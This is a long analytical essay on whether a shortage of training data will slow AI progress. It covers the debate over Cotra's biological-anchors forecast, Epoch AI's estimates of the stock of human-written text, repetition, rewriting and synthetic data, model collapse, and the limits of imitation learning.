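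The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that developers can usually get more data by paying for it. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend a tenth as much to hire 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to collect data and build training environments. greghb replied that this works for translated texts or annotated videos, and that such cases are familiar because they are easy. He thought it much harder to create data from which a model could learn a transformative task.

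By Cotra's figures, the short-horizon model needs 660 million years of experience, while Kokotajlo's staff would put in 10,000 years of work. The staff could not produce the samples themselves, so they would have to build tools that each generate a great many. To reach 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, each year of work would have to yield 65 billion. That is feasible in Go, where one short program can score any number of games, but not for a manager's decision that someone has to follow for two years to see whether it was right. Money can therefore buy enough data where a single piece of human work supports a vast number of attempts, or where the learner needs far fewer samples than Cotra assumes.

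Companies now spend money on data and environments, as Kokotajlo predicted. greghb had argued that the previous ten years had brought very little progress on data, and there has been more since. But buying data doesn't resolve greghb's main point, because companies can only buy data they know how to specify. Forethought expects data shortages to slow the early stages of a period in which AI speeds up its own development, but not to stop it.

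### One task, and how little people need

Kokotajlo also argued that data has to be available for only one transformative or dangerous task. greghb suspected that such tasks are not independent. A system that can answer any question can also translate, because one can ask it how to say a sentence in French. If most transformative tasks contain one another in this way, they probably need the same missing data.

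Karnofsky instead asked why economic transformations have been so rare in history if automating any one of five or more independent tasks would cause one. A single missing ingredient, such as cheap compute, could have blocked all of these transformations at once, which makes his doubt less convincing. Kokotajlo is right that a forecaster needs to consider only the easiest task that would be enough to transform the economy. But he gave no example of a task for which the data was within reach, and argued only that nobody had shown it to be out of reach for every task. Karnofsky suggested science and engineering, since developers can capture much of that work digitally.

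Kokotajlo's other argument was that people become generally intelligent from very little data, namely ordinary life, books and conversation. greghb answered that evolution had already shaped the infant brain, whereas Cotra's forecast is about transformers, which can do much less with a lifetime of experience. Kokotajlo countered that researchers might copy the brain's design or find that most of its complexity is unnecessary. Karnofsky sided with greghb and expected that developers would have to train a network extensively before it could learn as people do, though he called this far from obvious.

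Cotra's own probabilities also support greghb's argument. One of her anchors is the computation a brain performs by age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP. She gives this anchor only 5% probability, even after allowing a model roughly a thousand times as much computation, partly because she knows of no plausible way to improve sample efficiency dramatically in a short time. Kokotajlo may turn out to be right about AI, but his argument does not defend Cotra's forecast, because it assumes a different kind of learner.

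He also thought Cotra had already allowed for the problem. She leaves a 10% probability that none of her anchors is right, and he took about half of it to cover a severe shortage of data. He suggested that anyone more worried could raise the number in her spreadsheet. But he misread the 10%, which Cotra defines as the probability that every anchor fails "even given access to the requisite data and environments". Raising it could also overstate the effect of a data shortage, because in this case her calculation has transformative AI not arriving this century, whereas a shortage might delay it by only a few years.

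### Why Karnofsky kept the estimates

Karnofsky called greghb's objection one of the most compelling to the whole method, stronger than the points he had focused on in Yudkowsky's critique. He agreed that the forecast would be much better if it addressed data more fully, but he remained sympathetic to its numbers. He argued that compute was still an important bottleneck, and that if data became the bottleneck instead, developers would shift their efforts to it and have several decades to work on it. The Internet already held a massive amount of information and would keep growing, he argued, and developers could also monitor researchers and contractors at work or design products that collect data. He thought that competition among AI systems might also provide a rich enough environment, though it would require a lot of compute.

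The argument from incentives is good evidence that people will look hard for a solution. But Karnofsky concludes that they will probably find one if it is not prohibitively difficult, and greghb was asking whether it is prohibitively difficult. Karnofsky's suggestions for collecting data are more useful because readers can check them skill by skill. They are strongest for computer work whose results come quickly.

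### What a 2026 review found

Cotra's central estimate put transformative AI in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls that date implausibly late and attributes the error mainly to her rate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figures put the gain at about 200%. Tom Davidson made a similar mistake in his 2023 update of her model, which gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers.

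The review does not discuss whether the data would be available, but data may be part of the error it describes. Cotra based her rate of software progress mainly on a study of programs that classify images from one standard collection, so better data could hardly have contributed to it. Epoch AI's measure of software progress includes data quality. Cotra's 30% is close to the 24% a year that Patel and Han measured for model recipes alone, although their experiment was small. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that progress is slower on easy tasks such as the one in the image study, and both explanations may be true. If better data did contribute to software progress, leaving it out made Cotra's forecast too slow in this respect, the opposite of what greghb feared.

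Astral Codex Ten also considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are progressing through those that take hours. This confuses the length of a task that a model can finish with H, the experience it takes to judge a change during training. Developers first train these models to predict the next token, which is a very short horizon. Cotra thought it possible that long tasks do not require equally long samples, which would make the data easier to supply. If models trained this way can do hours of work, that is some evidence for this possibility.

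The earlier date weakens one of Karnofsky's reasons for keeping the estimates. He was counting on several decades to solve the data problem, and he had written that even with plentiful compute, fifteen years might not be enough to assemble the right training data and environments. If compute and algorithms arrive some twenty years sooner than Cotra expected, developers have that much less time to assemble them, although they are already spending heavily on the effort.

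## How much human-written text there is and how fast training uses it

Karnofsky expected the Internet to supply much of the data that AI developers would need. Whether it can depends on how much text people have put online and how quickly training sets grow. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them researchers at Epoch AI, estimated both in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they revised with a new method in 2024. They concluded that if training sets keep growing at their past rate, then between 2026 and 2032 a single training run will use all the public text people have written, with 2028 as the median estimate.

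### Estimating the raw stock

Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so the team estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured the share of pages containing each one in a large sample of clean web text. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 200 million results, the index should contain about 200 billion pages. Estimates from single words are noisy, but the median over all 100 was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

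Pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. At those values, about 250 billion pages would contain roughly 440 trillion tokens. Combining the uncertainty in each number gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They also estimated the amount of text by starting from people instead of pages. They used the large platforms' user statistics to estimate that people put between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024. They scaled this by the number of Internet users in each earlier year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens. The total includes private posts and messages that search engines cannot reach, so they treat it as an upper bound.

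The page count is the least certain number in the calculation. Google's programming interface, which the team used, reports about twice as many results for the same words as the ordinary search page. The web's growth rate is also unclear, because Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, and the team assumed 0% to 10% a year. An error in that rate would matter little, because growth of 20% a year instead of 10% would make the stock about 2.4 times larger after ten years, and training sets have been growing by about that factor every year.

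### Correcting for quality and repetition

Much web text is unsuitable for training. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues rely on, ordinary filters cut a Common Crawl sample to a fifth of its size, and models performed best when trained on the higher-quality half of what remained. From such results, they estimate that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance.

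Training on the same text more than once raises the figure again. An earlier study estimated the maximum gain at 3 to 15 times the original amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper end to 5 because larger gains would take so many passes that most of the compute would be wasted.

A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion distinct tokens worth training on. Counting each one four times to allow for repetition gives an "effective" stock of about 400 trillion, which is close to their projection for 2028. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give a rounder figure for the effective stock of about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

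### Projecting demand

To estimate demand, the team fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If the trend continued, the largest would have 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, which is about the whole effective stock.

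Developers cannot follow that trend without enough compute, so the team also made a projection from the largest training run that anyone is likely to afford. If a run takes 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, and uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = √(20/6 × FLOP). At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the team expected in 2028, this gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens. This projection matches the historical trend until around 2030 and then falls below it. The team gave the two projections equal weight.

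Demand for training text grows so fast that even a large error in the estimated stock makes little difference to when it runs out. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens lasts only about two and a half years longer than one of 100 trillion. The growth rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3 times a year. The smallest stock would run out in 2026 at the fastest growth rate, and the largest would run out in 2031 at the slowest, close to the published range of 2026 to 2032.

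Developers would reach the limit sooner if they trained small, cheap-to-run models on extra text. They would reach it in 2027 at five times the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, and in 2025 at a hundred times.

It is hard to delay running out of text by finding more. Private posts and messages would add a year and a half, if one company could obtain them all and the law allowed it. Villalobos told Nature in December 2024 that even a tenfold increase in the stock would add only about three years. Paying people to write is too expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

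The team did not predict that AI progress would stop at that point. Developers could keep enlarging their models while training them on the same 300 trillion tokens. The team calculated that this would be worth up to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. The brain-sized model would then have only one training token per parameter.

### Why the 2022 forecast gave an earlier date

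In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. They assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Curated text is scarce, so they estimated a supply of only about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. The finding that models can improve by training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

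Most of the correction therefore came from learning to use existing text. Better filtering could enlarge the usable stock again, so I think the estimate is less certain than its interval suggests.

### What developers have trained on since

If the trend had held, the largest training sets of 2026 would have about 58 trillion tokens. OpenAI and Google did not report the sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the comparison relies on companies that publish their models with a technical report. These reports include *Kimi K2* (Moonshot AI, 2025), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Arcee AI, 2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (Nvidia, 2026), *GLM-5* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026), and *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026). *Large language models and the entropy of English*, a 2025 paper on how predictable text is, gives the training set size of one open multilingual model.

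| Model | Year | Training tokens, trillions | Trend for that year, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 | 24 |
| Open multilingual model | 2025 or earlier | 36 | 24 |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25 | 58 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 58 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 2026 | 48, of which 26 in the text-only stage | 58 |

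None of the 2026 models reached the trend. MiMo-V2.6-Flash came closest, but only because Xiaomi added 22 trillion tokens in a stage that mixes text with images, video and audio. Xiaomi's use of text has hardly changed. It trained the previous Flash model on 27 trillion tokens, according to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and the text-only stages of both its October models used 26 trillion to 27 trillion. The largest text total among all these models was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2025, when it was 36 trillion.

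The totals are not strictly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with the developers' own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but other tokenizers would count more than 15 trillion in the same text. The total of 23 trillion in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) counts repeated text each time the model reads it, and at least 30% of it is web text written by a model. Both teams drew on collections that Nvidia had published, so several of these training sets overlap.

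There is some evidence that good text is getting scarce. Moonshot AI's researchers wrote in 2025 that high-quality human data was increasingly limited, so they wanted to learn more from each token. Zhipu's team updated its code collection and added more web pages containing code, but this yielded only 28% more distinct tokens. The team also trained a classifier to find useful facts in web pages of middling or low quality.

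But limited compute explains the flat totals at least as well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula that Villalobos and colleagues used gives about 6 trillion tokens for a run of that size. It is only a rough guide here, because it was fitted to models that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek already uses more than five times as much text, and it would gain little from more until it had enough compute to train a larger model. Companies with much more compute could use far more text, but they do not publish the size of their training sets.

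### Sites closing to crawlers

Website owners are also making their text harder to collect. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues examined the most-used web sources in three large cleaned datasets. In the best of these sources, the share of tokens blocked to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024, Nature reported. Longpre strongly suspected that the shortage was already affecting developers.

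Losing access to these sites would have only a modest effect on the forecast. Because the amount of text used in training grows 2.4 times a year, losing a third of the stock would bring the date forward by about six months. Developers may also still have text they copied before a site's owner closed it to them. But the closed sites are among the best sources, so losing a token from them probably does more harm than losing an average one. Publishers including *The New York Times* have also sued for compensation, and if the courts side with them, text will become more expensive, especially for university researchers.

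New text on the open web is also becoming less useful for training, because machines generate more and more of it. DeepSeek filters out automatically generated and templated pages, since training on too many of them can make models worse.

### Whether the shortage slowed AI

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that compute was still growing but data was not, because there is only one Internet, and he compared data to a fossil fuel. A year earlier, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10%.

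Other developers have since reported large gains from pretraining. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and wrote that the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any his team had seen. Moonshot AI increased the number of parameters from 1 trillion in Kimi K2 to 2.78 trillion in its next model, Kimi K3. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the model, Moonshot argues that pretraining has to catch up and claims that K3 gains about 2.5 times as much from scaling as K2 did.

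Both companies have products to promote, and neither claim shows that more text produced the gains. A larger or better-designed model can learn more from the same text. Sutskever could therefore be right that text is finite even if pretraining has kept improving.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model, is the best available check on the overall effect of a text shortage. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year from April 2024 onwards, nearly twice the previous rate. If a shortage of text had slowed AI as a whole, the rise should have weakened during these two years, when the published text totals levelled off, but it did not.

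Growth in the amount of text used to train published models has therefore probably slowed, but there is no sign that this slowed AI progress. The index cannot show how fast progress would have been with unlimited text. Developers also put more effort into reinforcement learning in this period, which may have made up for weaker gains from pretraining. And because the index includes only tests that can be scored, it provides little evidence about work that lacks both good data and good tests.

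## Repeating, rewriting and generating text

A developer who has used all the good text on the web can train on it again, have a model rewrite it, or have a model write more. All three allow more pretraining without changing the method. Repeating and rewriting help a model learn more of what people have already written. Generated text could also contain things that nobody has written down, but it is useful only if developers can tell which of it is right.

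### How many times a model can read the same text

An epoch is one pass over a training set. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much extra epochs help. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens and varied only how many of those tokens were distinct. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

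They then fitted a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Under this formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text and sixteen are worth about 10.5. Further repetition can never be worth more than about 16 epochs of fresh text in total.

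Repetition also uses a great deal of compute. With 100 million distinct tokens, the team got the best loss from models with 20 to 60 times the usually recommended number of parameters and epochs, which took about 7,000 times as much compute. That might be worthwhile if compute were plentiful and text scarce.

In the formula, the value of repetition can shrink to zero but never become negative. In practice, a model that reads the same text too often starts to overfit: it memorises the text, and its predictions on new text get worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including those with 44 epochs, and acknowledged that their formula does not describe it.

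*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. The penalty rises with each extra epoch, and it rises faster for a large model with little text, as a developer with too much compute would have. Beyond a certain point, the new law gives a larger model and fewer epochs than the older formula. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted new text better.

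### Pushing the limit back

Much of the overfitting comes from settings that developers chose for training on plentiful text. One such setting is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced their penalty by about 70%.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how best to train a model on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. They increased weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual value and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, which is called ensembling. They estimated that an ordinary recipe, which already repeats the text, would need 5.17 times as much data to match this one, even with infinite compute. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but the team trained a single small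 model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

With a fixed amount of text, the training recipe of Lovelace and colleagues produces worse models once compute passes a certain level. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to the size of each run and added ensembling. On 100 million tokens, the loss kept falling up to 10²⁰ FLOP, about ten times the budget at which the older recipe did best.

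Another remedy is to change the text a little each time the model reads it. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Ordinary training gave its best result at epoch 16 and then got steadily worse. They then replaced 5% of the tokens at random, reversed half of the passages, and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead. With these changes, the best result came at epoch 68, and the loss fell from 4.015 to 3.805. The average score on five benchmarks rose only from 41.0% to 42.9%, so the lower loss brought little extra ability at this size.

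Diffusion language models have this kind of variety built in, because they learn to restore text that is damaged in a new way each time. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that they overtake ordinary language models when both are trained on the same text many times. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a diffusion model trained on a billion tokens for 480 epochs scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Diffusion models still overfit eventually, but later than ordinary models do. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports a similar delay for sparse models, in which only some of the parameters are active.

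The brain-sized model from the earlier example had one distinct token per parameter, and several of these teams trained successfully with fewer per parameter. But none of them used more than about six billion distinct tokens, while the largest published training sets have tens of trillions. Kim and colleagues expect their savings to hold for larger datasets, but even then they would be a one-time gain. At the growth rate Villalobos and colleagues found, a fivefold saving would postpone the shortage by less than two years.

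Most developers repeat only their scarcest material and fill the rest of the training run with fresh web text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), at Tsinghua University and the technology company ByteDance, tested this arrangement in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They found that mathematical text was worth repeating about five times, and code, Wikipedia and medical text fewer times. Larger models could take slightly more repetition, but they also received proportionally more text in total. When Li and colleagues kept the total fixed, larger models overfit sooner, which is consistent with Lovelace and colleagues' results. A developer short of good mathematics but not of web pages can therefore repeat the mathematics safely, while one short of all text is in the worse position that Lovelace and colleagues describe.

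### Having a model rewrite the text

In source rephrasing, a developer chooses good web documents and has a language model restate each one, perhaps as a question and answer or a set of notes. The new versions go into the training set alongside the originals. The facts come from the document rather than from the model's memory, as they would in a textbook the model wrote from scratch.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) use one model to rewrite existing text as training data for another. For example, the rewriting model turns a sentence saying that the Delphi method came from the American military in the 1950s and 1960s into a question about the method's origin, with the answer attached. They trained the rewriting model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source, and text that the model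 in training had not yet learned. When the model in training stopped improving, they updated the rewriting model and produced a new batch of text.

The main test used 800 million tokens of human text, a tenth of what the usual rule recommends for a model with 400 million parameters. Repeating the text until the model stopped improving was equivalent to training on 6.6 billion fresh tokens. Adding the rewritten versions was equivalent to 34.1 billion. The average score on nine benchmarks was 46.8% with repetition, 50.3% with rewriting and 51.2% with the same total amount of fresh human text. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the scores were 58.6% with rewriting and 57.8% with fresh text.

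It would be surprising if rewritten text taught a model more than the same amount of new text. The benchmarks may explain some of the gain, since they consist of questions and so do some of the rewritten documents. The rewriter had also already trained on far more than the 800 million tokens, so it could add information they lacked. To prevent this, Yu and Xiong trained it to stay faithful to the source, which raised the share of faithful reformatted documents from 34.8% to 96.1%. But they used another model to judge faithfulness, so some outside information may have got through.

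Several developers already use rewriting on a large scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) lists Moonshot AI and xAI among the companies that have built large collections of rephrased text, and reports that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data, training data written by a model, as a key innovation in GPT-5. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* gives the most detailed figures. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, about 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. These tokens were part of a 20 trillion token mixture, and Arcee AI sampled 17 trillion tokens from it for training. This implies that about 40% of the mixture was synthetic, compared with at least 30% for the German and English model mentioned earlier. Some of the training totals in the previous section therefore overstate how much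 human text developers used.

### How rare cases disappear

If models train on text that other models wrote, their mistakes may accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each new model trains on the previous one's output, the tails of the original distribution disappear. The tails are the rare cases, such as unusual facts, styles and topics. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) describes how errors compound from one generation to the next until the output degenerates, which is called model collapse.

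The simplest cause is chance. Suppose people wrote 1,000 documents, one of which is about a rare topic. A model trained on them writes each new document about that topic with a probability of one in a thousand. If the next model trains only on 1,000 documents written by the first, the chance that none of them covers the topic is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that has never encountered the topic won't write about it, so the loss is permanent. The table gives the chance that a topic has vanished after one, five and ten such generations.

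| Human documents on the topic, out of 1,000 | After 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

A larger corpus protects any given topic, but some other topics will always appear only once or twice. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally studied a simplified process of this kind in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024).

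Real models lose the tails faster, because developers usually set them to favour likely words over unlikely ones. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured this by fine-tuning a language model on Wikipedia text and having it generate new text under several such settings. The generated text had a narrower tail than the original. Yu and Xiong found the same weakness in their rewriter. After training, its output kept much more of the variety of human text than before, but was still slightly more predictable than the originals.

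### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

In the example above, each generation's data replaces all earlier data, which a sensible developer would avoid. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if developers add the synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it.

To see why, suppose each generation in the example adds 1,000 model-written documents to the existing ones. The human document on the rare topic remains, so the topic cannot vanish. Its share of the corpus still drifts at random, but by less each time, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. If replacing the whole corpus adds one unit of variance (a measure of random drift) per generation, the total after ten generations is ten units. With accumulation, the generations add 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total never exceeds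 0.65.

This is convincing but incomplete, because the share of human text falls with every batch. *ForTIFAI* (2025) builds its test of collapse around this decline, lowering the real share over six stages from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and finally 15%. Researchers still dispute how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data replaces real data completely, and shows that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability requires a sufficiently high proportion of real data.

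The most pessimistic result concerns the share of training data that is synthetic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. If that held for large language models, Trinity Large should have gained little from its enormous training set, about 40% of which was synthetic.

Researchers disagree partly because they use "collapse" for several different failures. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether models get worse from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data keeps making a model better. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because its error could stop growing without ever falling to the level that fresh human text would allow. A developer who has run out of text needs to know whether adding synthetic text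 to human text gives a better model than human text alone, which neither test quite answers. Yu and Xiong found that it does, at least for small models and a few rounds of rewriting. They also found that discarding earlier batches and training only on the latest one lost much of the gain, which agrees with Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

The theoretical results also mostly assume that nobody selects among the model's outputs. Developers can reject bad text before training on it, and people who publish machine-written text on the web have often chosen or corrected it first.

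### Where new information can come from

A model's output depends on its parameters, its prompt and a series of random choices. The parameters come from training, so text that the model writes cannot give a later model information about the world that was not in the training data or the prompt. Rewriting can still help, because models learn only part of what is in a text the first time they train on it.

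Reasoning is a partial exception. A model that thinks for an hour may derive a result that was implicit in what it knew, and developers can then train a faster model on that result. Forethought expects AI companies to produce better training examples this way. But long reasoning also produces errors, and a model trained on its own unchecked errors learns them too.

Checking turns generated text into a source of new information. Suppose a model solves one problem in ten and makes 1,000 attempts. Without a check, 90% of its new training data is wrong. A check that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones passes 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 69% of the data is right. If the problems are harder and the model solves only one in a hundred, the same check passes 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the data is right. A check that was good enough for easy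 problems may therefore do harm on hard ones, so checks have to become more reliable as problems get harder.

The check can also come from a labeller instead of a computer program. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a model generates a large pool of new instructions, the developers select some of them, and a strong, verified labeller writes the answers. Each new version of the model trains on the original human data plus everything the labeller has answered so far. The new information comes from the labeller. If the labeller is a stronger model, its knowledge also had to come from somewhere, and developers building the strongest model have no stronger model to use.

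The kinds of text that developers might generate differ greatly in how well anyone can check them.

| Kind of text | Outside check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The code runs and passes its tests | Faults the tests do not cover, poor design |
| Formal proofs | A proof-checking program verifies every step | Whether the theorem is interesting, or states what its author meant |
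| Problems with known answers | Compare the final answer | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Rewritten documents | Compare with the source | Errors in the source |
| Reports of experiments | Run the experiment | Little, if others repeat it, but it is slow and costs money |
| History, advice, business plans, literary criticism | Expert judgement, or events years later | Much, because experts disagree and events have many causes |

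Code and formal mathematics come closest to Go. Developers can generate as much of this material as they can pay for, provided they keep finding new problems worth solving, and they also use automatic checks on it in reinforcement learning. For most other writing, people must do the checking, or models that imitate their judgements. Forethought notes that, with current methods, training on purely synthetic data often gives worse results than training on a mixture that includes some human text.

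Forethought also suggests that AI systems may lack training data on techniques they invent themselves. Current models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, answers to questions and programs that use it. A newly invented technique would have none of these, and a few AI-written papers would not make up for that. The AI would have to write a large and varied collection of examples, which Forethought expects to be possible but resource-intensive. In machine learning, at least, the AI could run each example to see whether it works. In a field without such a test, a misunderstanding in the first paper could spread through all the tutorials.

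## Learning by acting, and why recordings do not replace it

Interactive experience, the data a learner produces by acting, is much scarcer than recordings of other people's work. Both show situations and actions, so the question is what recordings lack.

Thousands of hours of video of good drivers would show how to hold a car in the middle of its lane, but almost never a car drifting towards the kerb, because good drivers rarely drift. A system that learns from the video will make small errors that take it into situations where no driver showed it what to do. The video also doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had braked a second later. A system that drives for itself, on a road or in a simulator, learns how to recover from drifting and what happens when it brakes later, and it gets the most practice at correcting the mistakes it actually makes.

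### How small copying errors add up

In imitation learning, a system learns from demonstrations to act as an expert does. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the system's losses can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restated the result and developed a remedy.

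The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, in which the developer trains the system to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the system picks the wrong action on a share e of steps in situations that the expert encountered. The system's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as e·T². This is because at each of the T steps, the system has a chance e of making a mistake, which may put it in a situation that the recordings never covered. It may then go wrong on all the remaining steps, of which there can be almost T.

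The remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains a first system on demonstrations and lets it act. The expert then gives the right action for each situation the system reached. The developer adds these corrections to the data, trains a new system on all of it, and repeats the process. If the final system makes errors at a rate e in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most u·e·T, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

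With e = 0.0001, the system chooses correctly 99.99% of the time. If T = 1,000 and a mistake causes no further mistakes (u = 1), a system trained with corrections makes at most 0.1 extra mistakes per run, or one in every ten runs. For a system trained only on recordings, the limit is 100 per run. Ross and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of mistakes in an example where the system predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. The formula is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4e) + 1/2, which gives about 47 mistakes here. The table extends the calculation to shorter and longer tasks.

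| Steps in the task | Limit with corrections, e·T | Expected mistakes in the sequence example | Limit with recordings only, e·T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 47 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2,839 | 10,000 |

In the example, an error rate that causes half a mistake on average in a 100-step task ruins more than a quarter of a 10,000-step task.

The comparison somewhat favors DAgger because it assumes the same e in both cases, although a system may make more errors in the situations it reaches itself than in the expert's. Corrections also help only if the expert could recover from the mistake. When one wrong action can spoil the whole task, u is as large as T and the two limits are the same. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no method avoids quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the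 expert at will. DAgger also requires a lot of work from the expert, because the number of rounds needed for its guarantee grows roughly in proportion to T.

### When recordings are enough

More recent theory gives better guarantees for learning from recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses copying systems trained with the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the system gives to the expert's actions and is also the usual loss for language models. The analysis assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed for a pass-or-fail task does not depend on the task's length. If each step can add to the task's loss, that loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

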